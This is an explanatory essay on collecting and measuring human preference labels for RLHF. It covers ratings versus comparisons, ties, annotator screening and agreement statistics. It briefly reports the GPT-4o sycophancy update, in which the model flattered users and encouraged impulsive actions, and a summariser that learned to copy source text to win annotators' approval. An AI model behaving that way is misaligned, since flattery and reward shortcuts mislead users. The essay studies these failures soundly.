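*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) and a follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), explain that ratings can be less informative than comparisons because people may make different errors when they score than when they compare. If the errors were the same, two scores would contain at least as much information as a choice, since checking which is higher turns them into a comparison. In experiments on a variety of tasks, however, the average error per answer was often much larger for scores. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020)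 reuses data from six of these crowdsourced tasks, in which workers judged things like the relevance of search results on a scale of 0 to 100 and the quality of taglines from 0 to 10.

The 2014 paper concludes that comparisons give better estimates when the error in comparing is low enough. To estimate roughly how low, suppose a score equals an output's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation s, and a choice depends on the true difference plus a random error with standard deviation t. For two outputs of nearly equal quality, the information about the gap between them is 1/(2s²) from a pair of scores and 2/(πt²) from one choice. If people compared by silently scoring both outputs, t would be 1.41s, and the choice would provide only 64% as much information as the two scores. The choice provides more once t falls below 1.13s, so seeing the outputs side by side has to reduce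 the error by at least 20%. This assumes that one person scores both outputs. When different people score them, some score higher than others, which adds to s, so a much smaller reduction is enough.

Studies that tried both formats on the same material disagree about whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2021) showed 100 online participants videos of an animated figure that gestured as it spoke. Each participant judged ten pairs of videos twice, once by choosing the more human-like of the two and once by rating each from 1 to 5. The average of 12 people's answers had a reliability of 0.77 for choices and 0.62 for ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 25 people would have to rate the videos to match the reliability of 12 people comparing them.

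However, those figures describe averages, and most preference datasets have one answer per pair. Wolfert and colleagues measured agreement at the level of individual participants using kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings, both poor. Comparing took about 25 seconds per pair and rating about 31, though participants could play both videos at once only in the comparison task. Both formats led to the same conclusion about which gesture-generating systems were better, and Wolfert and colleagues found no strong evidence for preferring either format.

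Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a similar test on the kind of text that RLHF uses. They took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from a public Anthropic dataset. Two of 33 computer science students judged each item in two formats at different times. In one format, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and marked whether it was a little or much better, or they chose neither.

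Annotators agreed slightly more on the numerical answers when giving single ratings (kappa of 0.48) than when comparing answers (0.43). Agreement on which answer was better was slightly higher for direct choices, at 0.40, than for preferences implied by the ratings, at 0.38. Neither gap is large, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference labels are of higher quality. They deliberately kept the instructions vague about what "quality" meant, which probably lowered agreement in both formats.

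Only about a quarter of the pairs that produced strong disagreement in one format, comparisons or ratings, also did so in the other. When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's choices with the same student's ratings, the two matched on 60% of items. They take this as a sign that the formats may measure different things. But the students never repeated a task in the same format, so some of the mismatch could be because they answered inconsistently.

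*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to comparisons. Eight people agreed on 95% of choices about which caption fitted its picture better, while their ratings correlated at only 0.65. But the test had ten questions, and in most of them the better caption was at least two points ahead on a five-point scale. People agree easily on pairs like that, and two outputs from one language model rarely differ that much in quality.

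### When ratings and choices contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ratings with direct choices on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between two answers or called them equal. When Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into choices by comparing the two scores, the result matched the direct choices for only 40.6% of pairs.

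The remaining 59% sounds like a flat contradiction, but most of it isn't.

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

When ratings and pairwise choices both produced a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time. But different people did the rating and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Much of the mismatch between formats may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

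Bansal and colleagues think annotators also look for different things in each format, but their evidence is thin. They write in their abstract that people rated dense answers higher and favoured accuracy when comparing. But in the example they discuss at length, the people comparing liked the denser answer and found the other dull, while the people rating marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions.

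For anyone building a model, their more important finding is that the kind of feedback that looks better depends on how the model is tested. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, with GPT-3.5 supplying the labels, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for ratings. A developer who trains on comparisons and then tests by comparison is therefore using the test that favors that training method.

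*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, compares reward models trained on ratings with reward models trained on choices between answers. Annotators rated two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose between the answers on a six-level scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on the different labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model should give the better answer the higher score.

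| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices alone | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Written reasons for the choices | 88.1 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and choices did about equally well, provided that training also used the strength of each choice. Combining them did better than either alone, and a further adjustment to the model's weights raised the score to 94.1. The two may add to each other because ratings on a coarse scale miss small differences that a choice can record. When both answers in a pair had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still leaned towards one of them in 45.5% of cases.

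This is good evidence about what a reward model can learn from each format, but weaker evidence about how people judge, because each annotator scored both answers before choosing between them. Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which annotators disagreed sharply or their preferences cancelled out, so the remaining choices were cleaner than most projects would get.

### What each format leaves out

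A comparison records which output an annotator prefers but not whether either is good, and a reward model trained on comparisons can't recover that information. NVIDIA's best comparison-trained model scored the RewardBench answers between −33.5 and 2.7, and no score in that range marks an acceptable answer. NVIDIA's ratings-trained model scored them between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every answer below 3. The comparison model can only pick the best answer in a batch, which may still be bad.

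*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a label of good, normal or bad to the answers in some pairs. The labels tie the scores to a fixed scale, but they changed average accuracy across the benchmarks by at most a point.

A tie option lets annotators say that they see no difference. The standard loss can learn from these ties. Christiano and colleagues counted each one as half a choice for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties because they thought the loss could not learn from a pair without a winner, but this loses the information that the two outputs are about equally good.

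NVIDIA ruled out ties to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. As a result, the dataset records a nearly random choice between two equal answers the same way as a firm preference. Allowing ties also has a drawback, because people differ in how readily they use them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators marked between 0% and 25.7% of pairs as ties, and those who did so more often agreed less with the group.

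Graded strength records how much better the winner is. According to Lambert, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for early versions of Claude. Strength can help, depending on how training uses it. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by its strength, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one, and RewardBench accuracy rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Another method, which pushes the two scores apart by at least the strength, gave no improvement. Strength also brings back a milder form of the problem that Ziegler and colleagues had with ratings, since annotators differ on what counts as "much better" rather than "slightly better".

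Picking the best of several outputs saves reading. An annotator has to understand the prompt only once, and Ziegler and colleagues gave this as their reason for showing four outputs instead of two. The training formula extends Bradley–Terry:

P(output i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

If four outputs have scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, the top one has a 51% chance of being picked. A single pick settles the three pairs that include the winner, out of six possible pairs. It doesn't record how the other three outputs rank, or whether the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner or much worse.

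A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output takes even less effort, and chatbot users provide it for free. Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that trains on such votes without needing pairs. But voters have nothing to compare the answer with, so they may not notice what is missing, like the shopper who sees only one music dictionary. They are also the people the answers are about, and may enjoy agreement more than correction.

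According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic when it was released on 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

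The thumbs ratings were not solely to blame. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's own testers had found the flattering model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the A/B results were positive. If OpenAI had instead shown people an answer from each model and asked them to choose, they might well have rewarded flattery too. Both the thumbs ratings and the A/B tests captured users' immediate reactions, not whether the advice turned out to be good.

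Written critiques give the reasons behind a choice. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of comparing summaries. Two people may choose differently because they disagree about which fault is worst, but still agree that both faults are real, which makes their work easier to check. However, a critique has to be converted into a number before it can be used as a training signal. NVIDIA collected a written reason for every choice and trained a model to produce the reasons before naming a winner. That model scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained on the winner alone scored 90.0. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 examples and the reasons were free-form, so more data or a stricter format might change the result. Lambert describes critiques as richer than choices but harder to collect and not often used in practice.

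Rubrics break quality into separate criteria, such as accuracy or length, and the annotator judges each one. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that an annotator can often tell whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, and struggles only when one summary is more accurate and another more complete. With a rubric, whoever combines the scores makes that trade-off instead of the annotator. NVIDIA's five qualities are a simple rubric, and a reward model that learned all five did slightly worse than one that learned helpfulness alone (92.4 against 93.0). Wang and colleagues note that the five goals can conflict, and that someone must choose weights to combine them into a single reward. With pairwise labels, each annotator weighs the qualities without recording the weights, and the reward model learns some average of them.

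### Human choices beside AI judges and automatic checks

Developers still train mostly on pairwise choices and, according to Lambert, keep any ratings as supplementary data. They need people's choices mainly for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone.

A program can make some preference pairs without any annotator. In mathematics, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", the developer samples one answer to the prompt with the instruction and another to the prompt without it, checks with code that the first obeys, and labels it as preferred. According to Lambert, such pairs can work better than pairs judged on general quality, but only in these narrow areas.

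AI judges are a much cheaper alternative to human annotators. Bansal and colleagues paid about $750 for 71,000 labels from GPT-3.5 and $1,000 for 6,000 labels from people, or about 1 cent against 17 cents each. GPT-3.5 matched the majority of three human annotators 60.5% of the time, nearly as often as a fourth person did (62.7%). Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the language models they tested agreed with people moderately well on which answer was better but poorly on how much better it was. The models also agreed with each other more than the student annotators agreed with each other, which may mean that the models share the same biases.

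NVIDIA found a sign that reward models learn an AI judge's preferences. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a rival reward model, beat NVIDIA's best by 91.4 to 85.7 on RewardBench's hard chat questions. The two models were within 2.2 points on the questions where human judgements set the right answer, but the rival led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had set it. The rival's published training data appears to include GPT-4's judgements, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the lead. If so, much of the apparent advantage came from predicting GPT-4's judgements, and a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed that.

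Companies also buy human comparisons to evaluate finished models. Lambert reports that Arena, the model-comparison site, reached annual revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to sell these tests. The datasets that laboratories publish are a poor guide to how many human labels they use in training, because few laboratories release human preference data along with the method for collecting it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the best open examples.

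HelpSteer2-Preference shows that a small set of human choices can raise a model's benchmark score considerably. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a final set of 6,766 pairs, then used it to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, the highest at the time (October 2024). GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses, so the evidence that these human choices improved the model came from an AI.

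## Choosing the pairs, the instructions and the annotators

A project that uses pairwise choices must decide which outputs to pair, what question to ask about them and whom to ask. Each decision affects how often two annotators pick the same answer. Some changes raise agreement by improving the labels, and others by making the question easier or removing annotators who disagreed.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

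How often people agree depends heavily on the pair. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train summarising models at OpenAI. The researchers also judged some of the pairs themselves. Their agreement with the annotators ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient annotators compared two summaries from the same trained model, to about 85%, when the most proficient annotators compared a model's summary with the one the post's author had written.

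That range reflects both the annotators' skill and the difficulty of the pairs. The researchers' agreement with one another is a clearer measure of difficulty. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest kind of pair and 80% on the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion seems to have settled many disagreements, perhaps because one person had missed an error that the other had seen. But their answers were then no longer independent, so the 95% may partly reflect persuasion.

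Pairing good outputs with bad ones raises agreement, but each label then gives less information about the gap between the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if each annotator independently picks A with probability P, two annotators make the same choice with probability P² + (1 − P)², which equals 1 − 2P(1 − P). The Fisher information, which measures how much one label reveals about the score gap, is P(1 − P), so it falls as expected agreement rises.

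| Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Expected agreement between two annotators | Information per label, relative to an even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 57% | 86% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 42% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 7% |

At a gap of 4, a developer would need about 14 labels to learn as much about the gap as from one label on an even pair. This calculation assumes that all disagreement is random. Developers also don't know the gap before collecting labels, so they have to guess which pairs are close.

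Two studies tested the trade-off by training language models, both using software instead of human annotators. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had one round of preference training. They compared three ways of choosing one pair to label per prompt: the two answers that the model itself scored closest together, the two it scored furthest apart, or an arbitrary two. Training on the closest pairs worked best, and training on the most distant pairs worked worst. The model's own scores had predicted the winner of the closest pairs only about 55% of the time, so it had a lot to learn from them. However, the labels came from a reward model that Yang and colleagues treated as always right, whereas people would have labelled many of those pairs almost at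 random.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each answer from 0 to 9. Models trained on pairs whose scores differed by two or three points did best. Averaged across several benchmarks, they did 1.3 points better than models trained on pairs one point apart and 5.4 points better than models trained on pairs at least four points apart. He and colleagues attribute this to noise in the closest pairs and overfitting on the most distant ones. Human annotators also make mistakes on close pairs, so a moderate distance is probably the safer target for human labels. If a developer can't achieve that, these results suggest that pairs that are too close are better than pairs that are too far apart.

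It also matters which model wrote each answer. He and colleagues got the best results by pairing an answer from the model in training with one from another model. But the trained model's average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9 when they arranged the data so that its own answer always lost, and to 23.4 when its own answer always won. If the source of an answer predicts its label, training can reward superficial features of that source's answers instead of quality.

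Prompts also differ in how much disagreement they cause. Ouyang and colleagues took most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model from users of an earlier version, removing near-duplicates and keeping at most about 200 prompts from any one organisation. Annotators marked 7.9% of the training prompts as ambiguous and 7.7% as requests for opinions. The necklace question is arguably both, since the answer depends on who the gift is for. Dropping such prompts would raise agreement, but users would still send them, and the reward model would have learned less about how to answer them.

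### Asking for a preference or applying a standard

An annotator comparing the two necklace answers can choose the one they like better or the one they think the developer would want. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a project should explicitly choose one of these approaches. They call labels that record annotators' own beliefs descriptive, and labels that apply a written standard prescriptive.

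Their experiment used 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators in three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and any two of them agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed on 93.7%. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. They agreed on 72.5%, no more than the first group, and the first and third groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Annotators who get a vague standard apparently fall back on their own views.

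If annotators are supposed to apply a standard, disagreement shows that someone misapplied it or that it doesn't cover the case, and the developer should correct the label or the guidelines. If annotators are supposed to give their own views, disagreement may be exactly what the developer wanted to record, or it may be a careless mistake. A developer who never chose between these two aims can't interpret the disagreement. High agreement under a written standard shows that people can apply the rules, but not that the rules are good.

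Instructions for preference labels usually name several qualities, so annotators need to know which matters most. Stiennon and colleagues listed six for summaries, beginning with whether the summary captures the essence of the post, then clarity and accuracy. They asked annotators to give more weight to the qualities near the top but gave no firm rule for trading them off. In one of their hard cases, a woman planning her wedding worries that she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses, and she is also having trouble organising her bridesmaids. Summary A covers both problems but wrongly states that she has doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

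OpenAI wrote more explicit rules for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. Annotators looked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness. They could choose a less truthful or less harmless output only if the difference was slight, the output was much more helpful, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. When two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or marked a tie if they couldn't tell.

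OpenAI had told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, though. Someone who followed both sets of instructions could have chosen a helpful answer containing an error when labelling the training data and rejected the same answer in the evaluation. A developer who pooled the two sets of labels would find contradictions caused by the change in instructions. Lambert notes that laboratories don't normally publish instructions like these. OpenAI published its full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

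Even these ranked criteria don't settle the necklace pair. If both answers are truthful and harmless, the choice depends on helpfulness. OpenAI's list of helpful behaviour includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not giving "overly long or rambling answers". Annotator 1 could argue that someone choosing a gift wants to know what to consider, and annotator 2 could reply that 356 words is too long for a choice between gold and silver. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them, which brings back personal preference. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators whose job is to make sure outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own view or their community's standards, and suggests that this may partly explain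 why agreement is often low.

A narrow instruction can remove one source of disagreement at a time. In the project described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators treated each summary's length as its budget, 100 tokens for a 100-token summary and 200 for a 200-token one, and picked the summary that used its budget better. Length then had an insignificant effect on the quality judgements. Stiennon and colleagues, who did not give that instruction, found that length accounted for about five percentage points of their best model's win rate against human-written summaries. On the necklace pair, the budget rule would probably produce more agreement, because annotators would only have to decide how well each answer uses its words, but the labels would no longer record whether anyone wanted a 356-word answer.

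### The copied summaries

Annotators can follow their instructions and still teach a model something its designers didn't want. This happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Their instructions described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that adds information not in the text. The instructions included nothing about copying.

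After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. An even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the text, beat the human-written summaries on 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles, and also beat the trained model.

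Copying the source text is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found that the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Annotators who marked down invented information were right to prefer the copies to that model's output. Accuracy doesn't explain why they also preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were taking a shortcut, since it is quick to check mainly whether the sentences appear in the source. The researchers didn't catch this in time because they were collecting labels continuously during training, which made quality control harder.

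Agreement among annotators can't reveal a shortcut they share. Ziegler and colleagues also labelled some items themselves, which is a better check. On Reddit summaries, where chance agreement was 25%, two researchers agreed 61% of the time. The paper's appendix reports 46% agreement between two annotators and 38% between a researcher and an annotator. However, the main text gives 46% for researchers and annotators.

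Stiennon and colleagues later found that the annotators' preference may have been reasonable. Their own annotators, whom they had trained much more carefully, also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries. In 20 of 143 cases they rated the three sentences higher by three points or more, so the researchers read those cases and the annotators' explanations. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that the reader would already have seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. These were the most extreme cases, but they show that the human-written summaries were a poor standard for comparison.

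### Training, testing and screening annotators

To avoid repeating the copying failure, Stiennon and colleagues worked closely with annotators and sent them large batches of comparisons. New annotators first did paid training on a shared set of items, and for some of these they immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the main work, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Between 10% and 20% of each person's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they disagreed. To detect changes in annotators' standards over time, the researchers also included comparisons between the same early model's summaries and human-written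 ones in most batches. The model's share of wins stayed roughly constant.

On one subset of pairs, these annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the two rates were about the same. More training could hardly have raised the annotators' rate unless the researchers first resolved their own disagreements.

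Who the annotators are and how they are trained can change the labels a great deal. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared labels for the same 209 pairs from two groups: highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and members of the public hired from outside. The in-house group agreed with GPT-4's labels 64% of the time and the outside group 44%. The groups differed in both education and training, so the study can't separate the two effects. Higher agreement with GPT-4 also doesn't necessarily mean the labels were better.

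Test items with known answers, like those Scale AI used for Ziegler and colleagues, are a cheaper way to find careless annotators. Scale AI's items tended to be easy, because trusted annotators had to agree on them first. The items also came from the original GPT-2, which copied far less than the trained model, so they would seldom have tested how annotators treated copied summaries. As the trained model's style moved away from the original's, annotators could have started to recognise the test items.

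OpenAI screened InstructGPT's annotators more directly. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these answers with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Chance can put a candidate on the wrong side of such a cutoff. On a 40-item test, for example, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run would have about a one-in-six chance of scoring below 75%.

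Screening can also raise agreement without making anyone judge more carefully. Suppose that 69% of candidates always prefer long answers to questions like the necklace one, 31% always prefer short ones, and the researchers prefer long ones. Two candidates picked at random would agree 57% of the time. If the researchers reject everyone who disagrees with them, agreement rises to 100%, and every label reflects the researchers' taste.

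According to Coyne, whether it is a fault to screen annotators by their agreement with the researchers depends on whose preferences the labels are meant to represent. OpenAI described the InstructGPT labels as an extension of its researchers' own preferences, so the screening makes sense there, but it would defeat the purpose of labels meant to represent the public. Coyne contrasts this with a 2022 Anthropic project in which the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The researchers did not filter annotators by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor.

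Removing annotators after they have labeled the data also has risks. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the workers who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve. Annotators' low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them still helped. These annotators had already passed the initial training, so the result doesn't show that a project can skip screening. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

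### A specification for the necklace question

If a developer wants to know what ordinary users would prefer when they ask questions like the one about the necklace, annotators should give their own preferences, because a written rule about length would decide the matter in advance. Most pairs should combine an answer from the current model with one from another model, and the existing reward model should give the two answers moderately different scores. Some pairs should be chosen at random as a check. Test items should contain obvious errors, such as an answer about earrings, so that nobody fails for having unusual taste.

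| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Prompt source | Questions from users who have consented, without near-duplicates and with a cap per user. Ambiguous questions stay in, and annotators flag them. |
| Question wording | "Imagine you asked this question. Which answer would you rather have received?" |
| Answer options | A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better, and a separate "can't judge" |
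| Labels per pair | One label on 90% of pairs, and five labels from different people on the other 10% |
| Repeated items | Each annotator sees 5% of their pairs again at least two weeks later, with the order of the answers swapped. |

Collecting extra labels on the shared pairs cost 40% more than labelling every pair once. Stiennon and colleagues usually chose to label new pairs instead, although taking the majority of three labels had raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

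A developer with a house style would do better to write it down, for example as a rule that a question offering two options gets an answer under 100 words unless the user asks for more. Annotators would then have little to disagree about, because the developer would already have chosen the short answer.

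## Measuring how far annotators agree

Under the specification for the necklace question, a tenth of the pairs get five labels each so that the project can measure agreement. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. If two annotators judge the same 100 pairs and choose the same answer on 73, their agreement rate is 73%. When more than two people label each pair, the rate is the average over all pairings of annotators.

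Two people tossing coins would also agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator gives each answer. If both choose A half the time and B half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means the annotators are 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Under a convention from 1977, kappas between 0.41 and 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement.

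The same 73% agreement gives a different kappa when one answer is much more common. If both annotators chose A 90% of the time, they would agree by chance on 82% of pairs, and kappa would be −0.5. Yes-or-no checks often have this problem, but preference labels rarely do, because a developer can shuffle which answer appears first. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was 0 because their answers gave no evidence that they would agree on which items were bad.

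Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

With two annotators and balanced labels, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as kappa, and 73% agreement gives 0.46 on both. Alpha also handles any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered answers. On a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a developer can measure disagreement as the squared distance between two answers, so that opposite ends count as a much larger disagreement than neighbouring answers. Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two but ignores the order of the answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev used alpha when they pooled each student's choices with the preferences implied by the same student's ratings, which gave four labels per pair. Alpha was 0.40 for the choices alone and 0.40 for the pooled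 labels, so adding labels from a second format did not make the dataset more consistent.

### Published figures and what they measured

The table gives agreement rates for six projects, with kappa in brackets, and only kappa for two more. The kappas for the OpenAI and Anthropic projects are calculated here, assuming that every option is equally popular.

Besides the OpenAI projects, the table includes Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), up to four people compared descriptions of sounds. *HelpSteer3-Preference*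 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2, has 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators.

| Source | Task | Annotators with each other | Annotators with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four story continuations | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
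| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two news summaries | 66.9% (0.34) | | |
| InstructGPT, screened annotators | Answers to mixed prompts | 72.6% (0.45) | | |
| InstructGPT, unscreened annotators | Answers to mixed prompts | 77.3% (0.55) | | |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | One of two chat replies | | about 63% (0.26) | |
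| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Better of two chat replies, or neither | 59% (0.40, weighted) | | |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Better of two research reports | 71.4% (0.43) | | |
| *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* | Better of two audio captions | (0.41 to 0.45) | | |
| Wang and colleagues | Two answers on a six-point scale | (0.89, weighted, after filtering) | | |

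Ziegler and colleagues report the lowest agreement, but their annotators chose among four outputs, so chance agreement was only 25%. Their researchers agreed 61% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.48. This is about the same as the 0.46 for Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, who agreed 73% of the time on pairs. The 38% and 46% for Ziegler and colleagues' annotators are low even after correcting for chance. These figures come from an appendix table based on 100 items per task. The main text gives different figures, probably because someone copied the wrong row.

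Even within one project, agreement figures may cover different pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' 72% covers their whole training set, but the 77% and 73% reported with it cover only pairs of summaries written by one small model. On the whole training set, annotators and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. In InstructGPT, surprisingly, annotators who had skipped the screening test agreed with one another more often than those who had passed it. Either the screening did little for agreement or the two groups judged pairs of different difficulty.

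Anthropic's researchers called their 63% agreement with crowdworkers poor, even though the test set excluded every pair on which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference. With about 320 examples, the figure has a margin of error of about five points. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

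How a project counts ties matters as much as any of this. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave identical answers on 59% of pairs, counting "no preference" as an answer. If a "no preference" from either student also counts as compatible with whatever the other chose, the figure is 81%. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent. Applying their rule to Dsouza and Kovatchev's figures gives about 72%, because both students chose an answer on roughly 69% of pairs and chose the same one on 50%. So students with deliberately vague instructions appear to agree as often as OpenAI's trained annotators, once the two projects count the same way. (The material was different, so this does not show that training is useless.)

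Filtering labels can affect measured agreement more than anything the annotators do. HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.89, about twice as high as most others in the table, was calculated after filtering. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three labels that agreed best and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. HelpSteer2's kappa comes from the same procedure.

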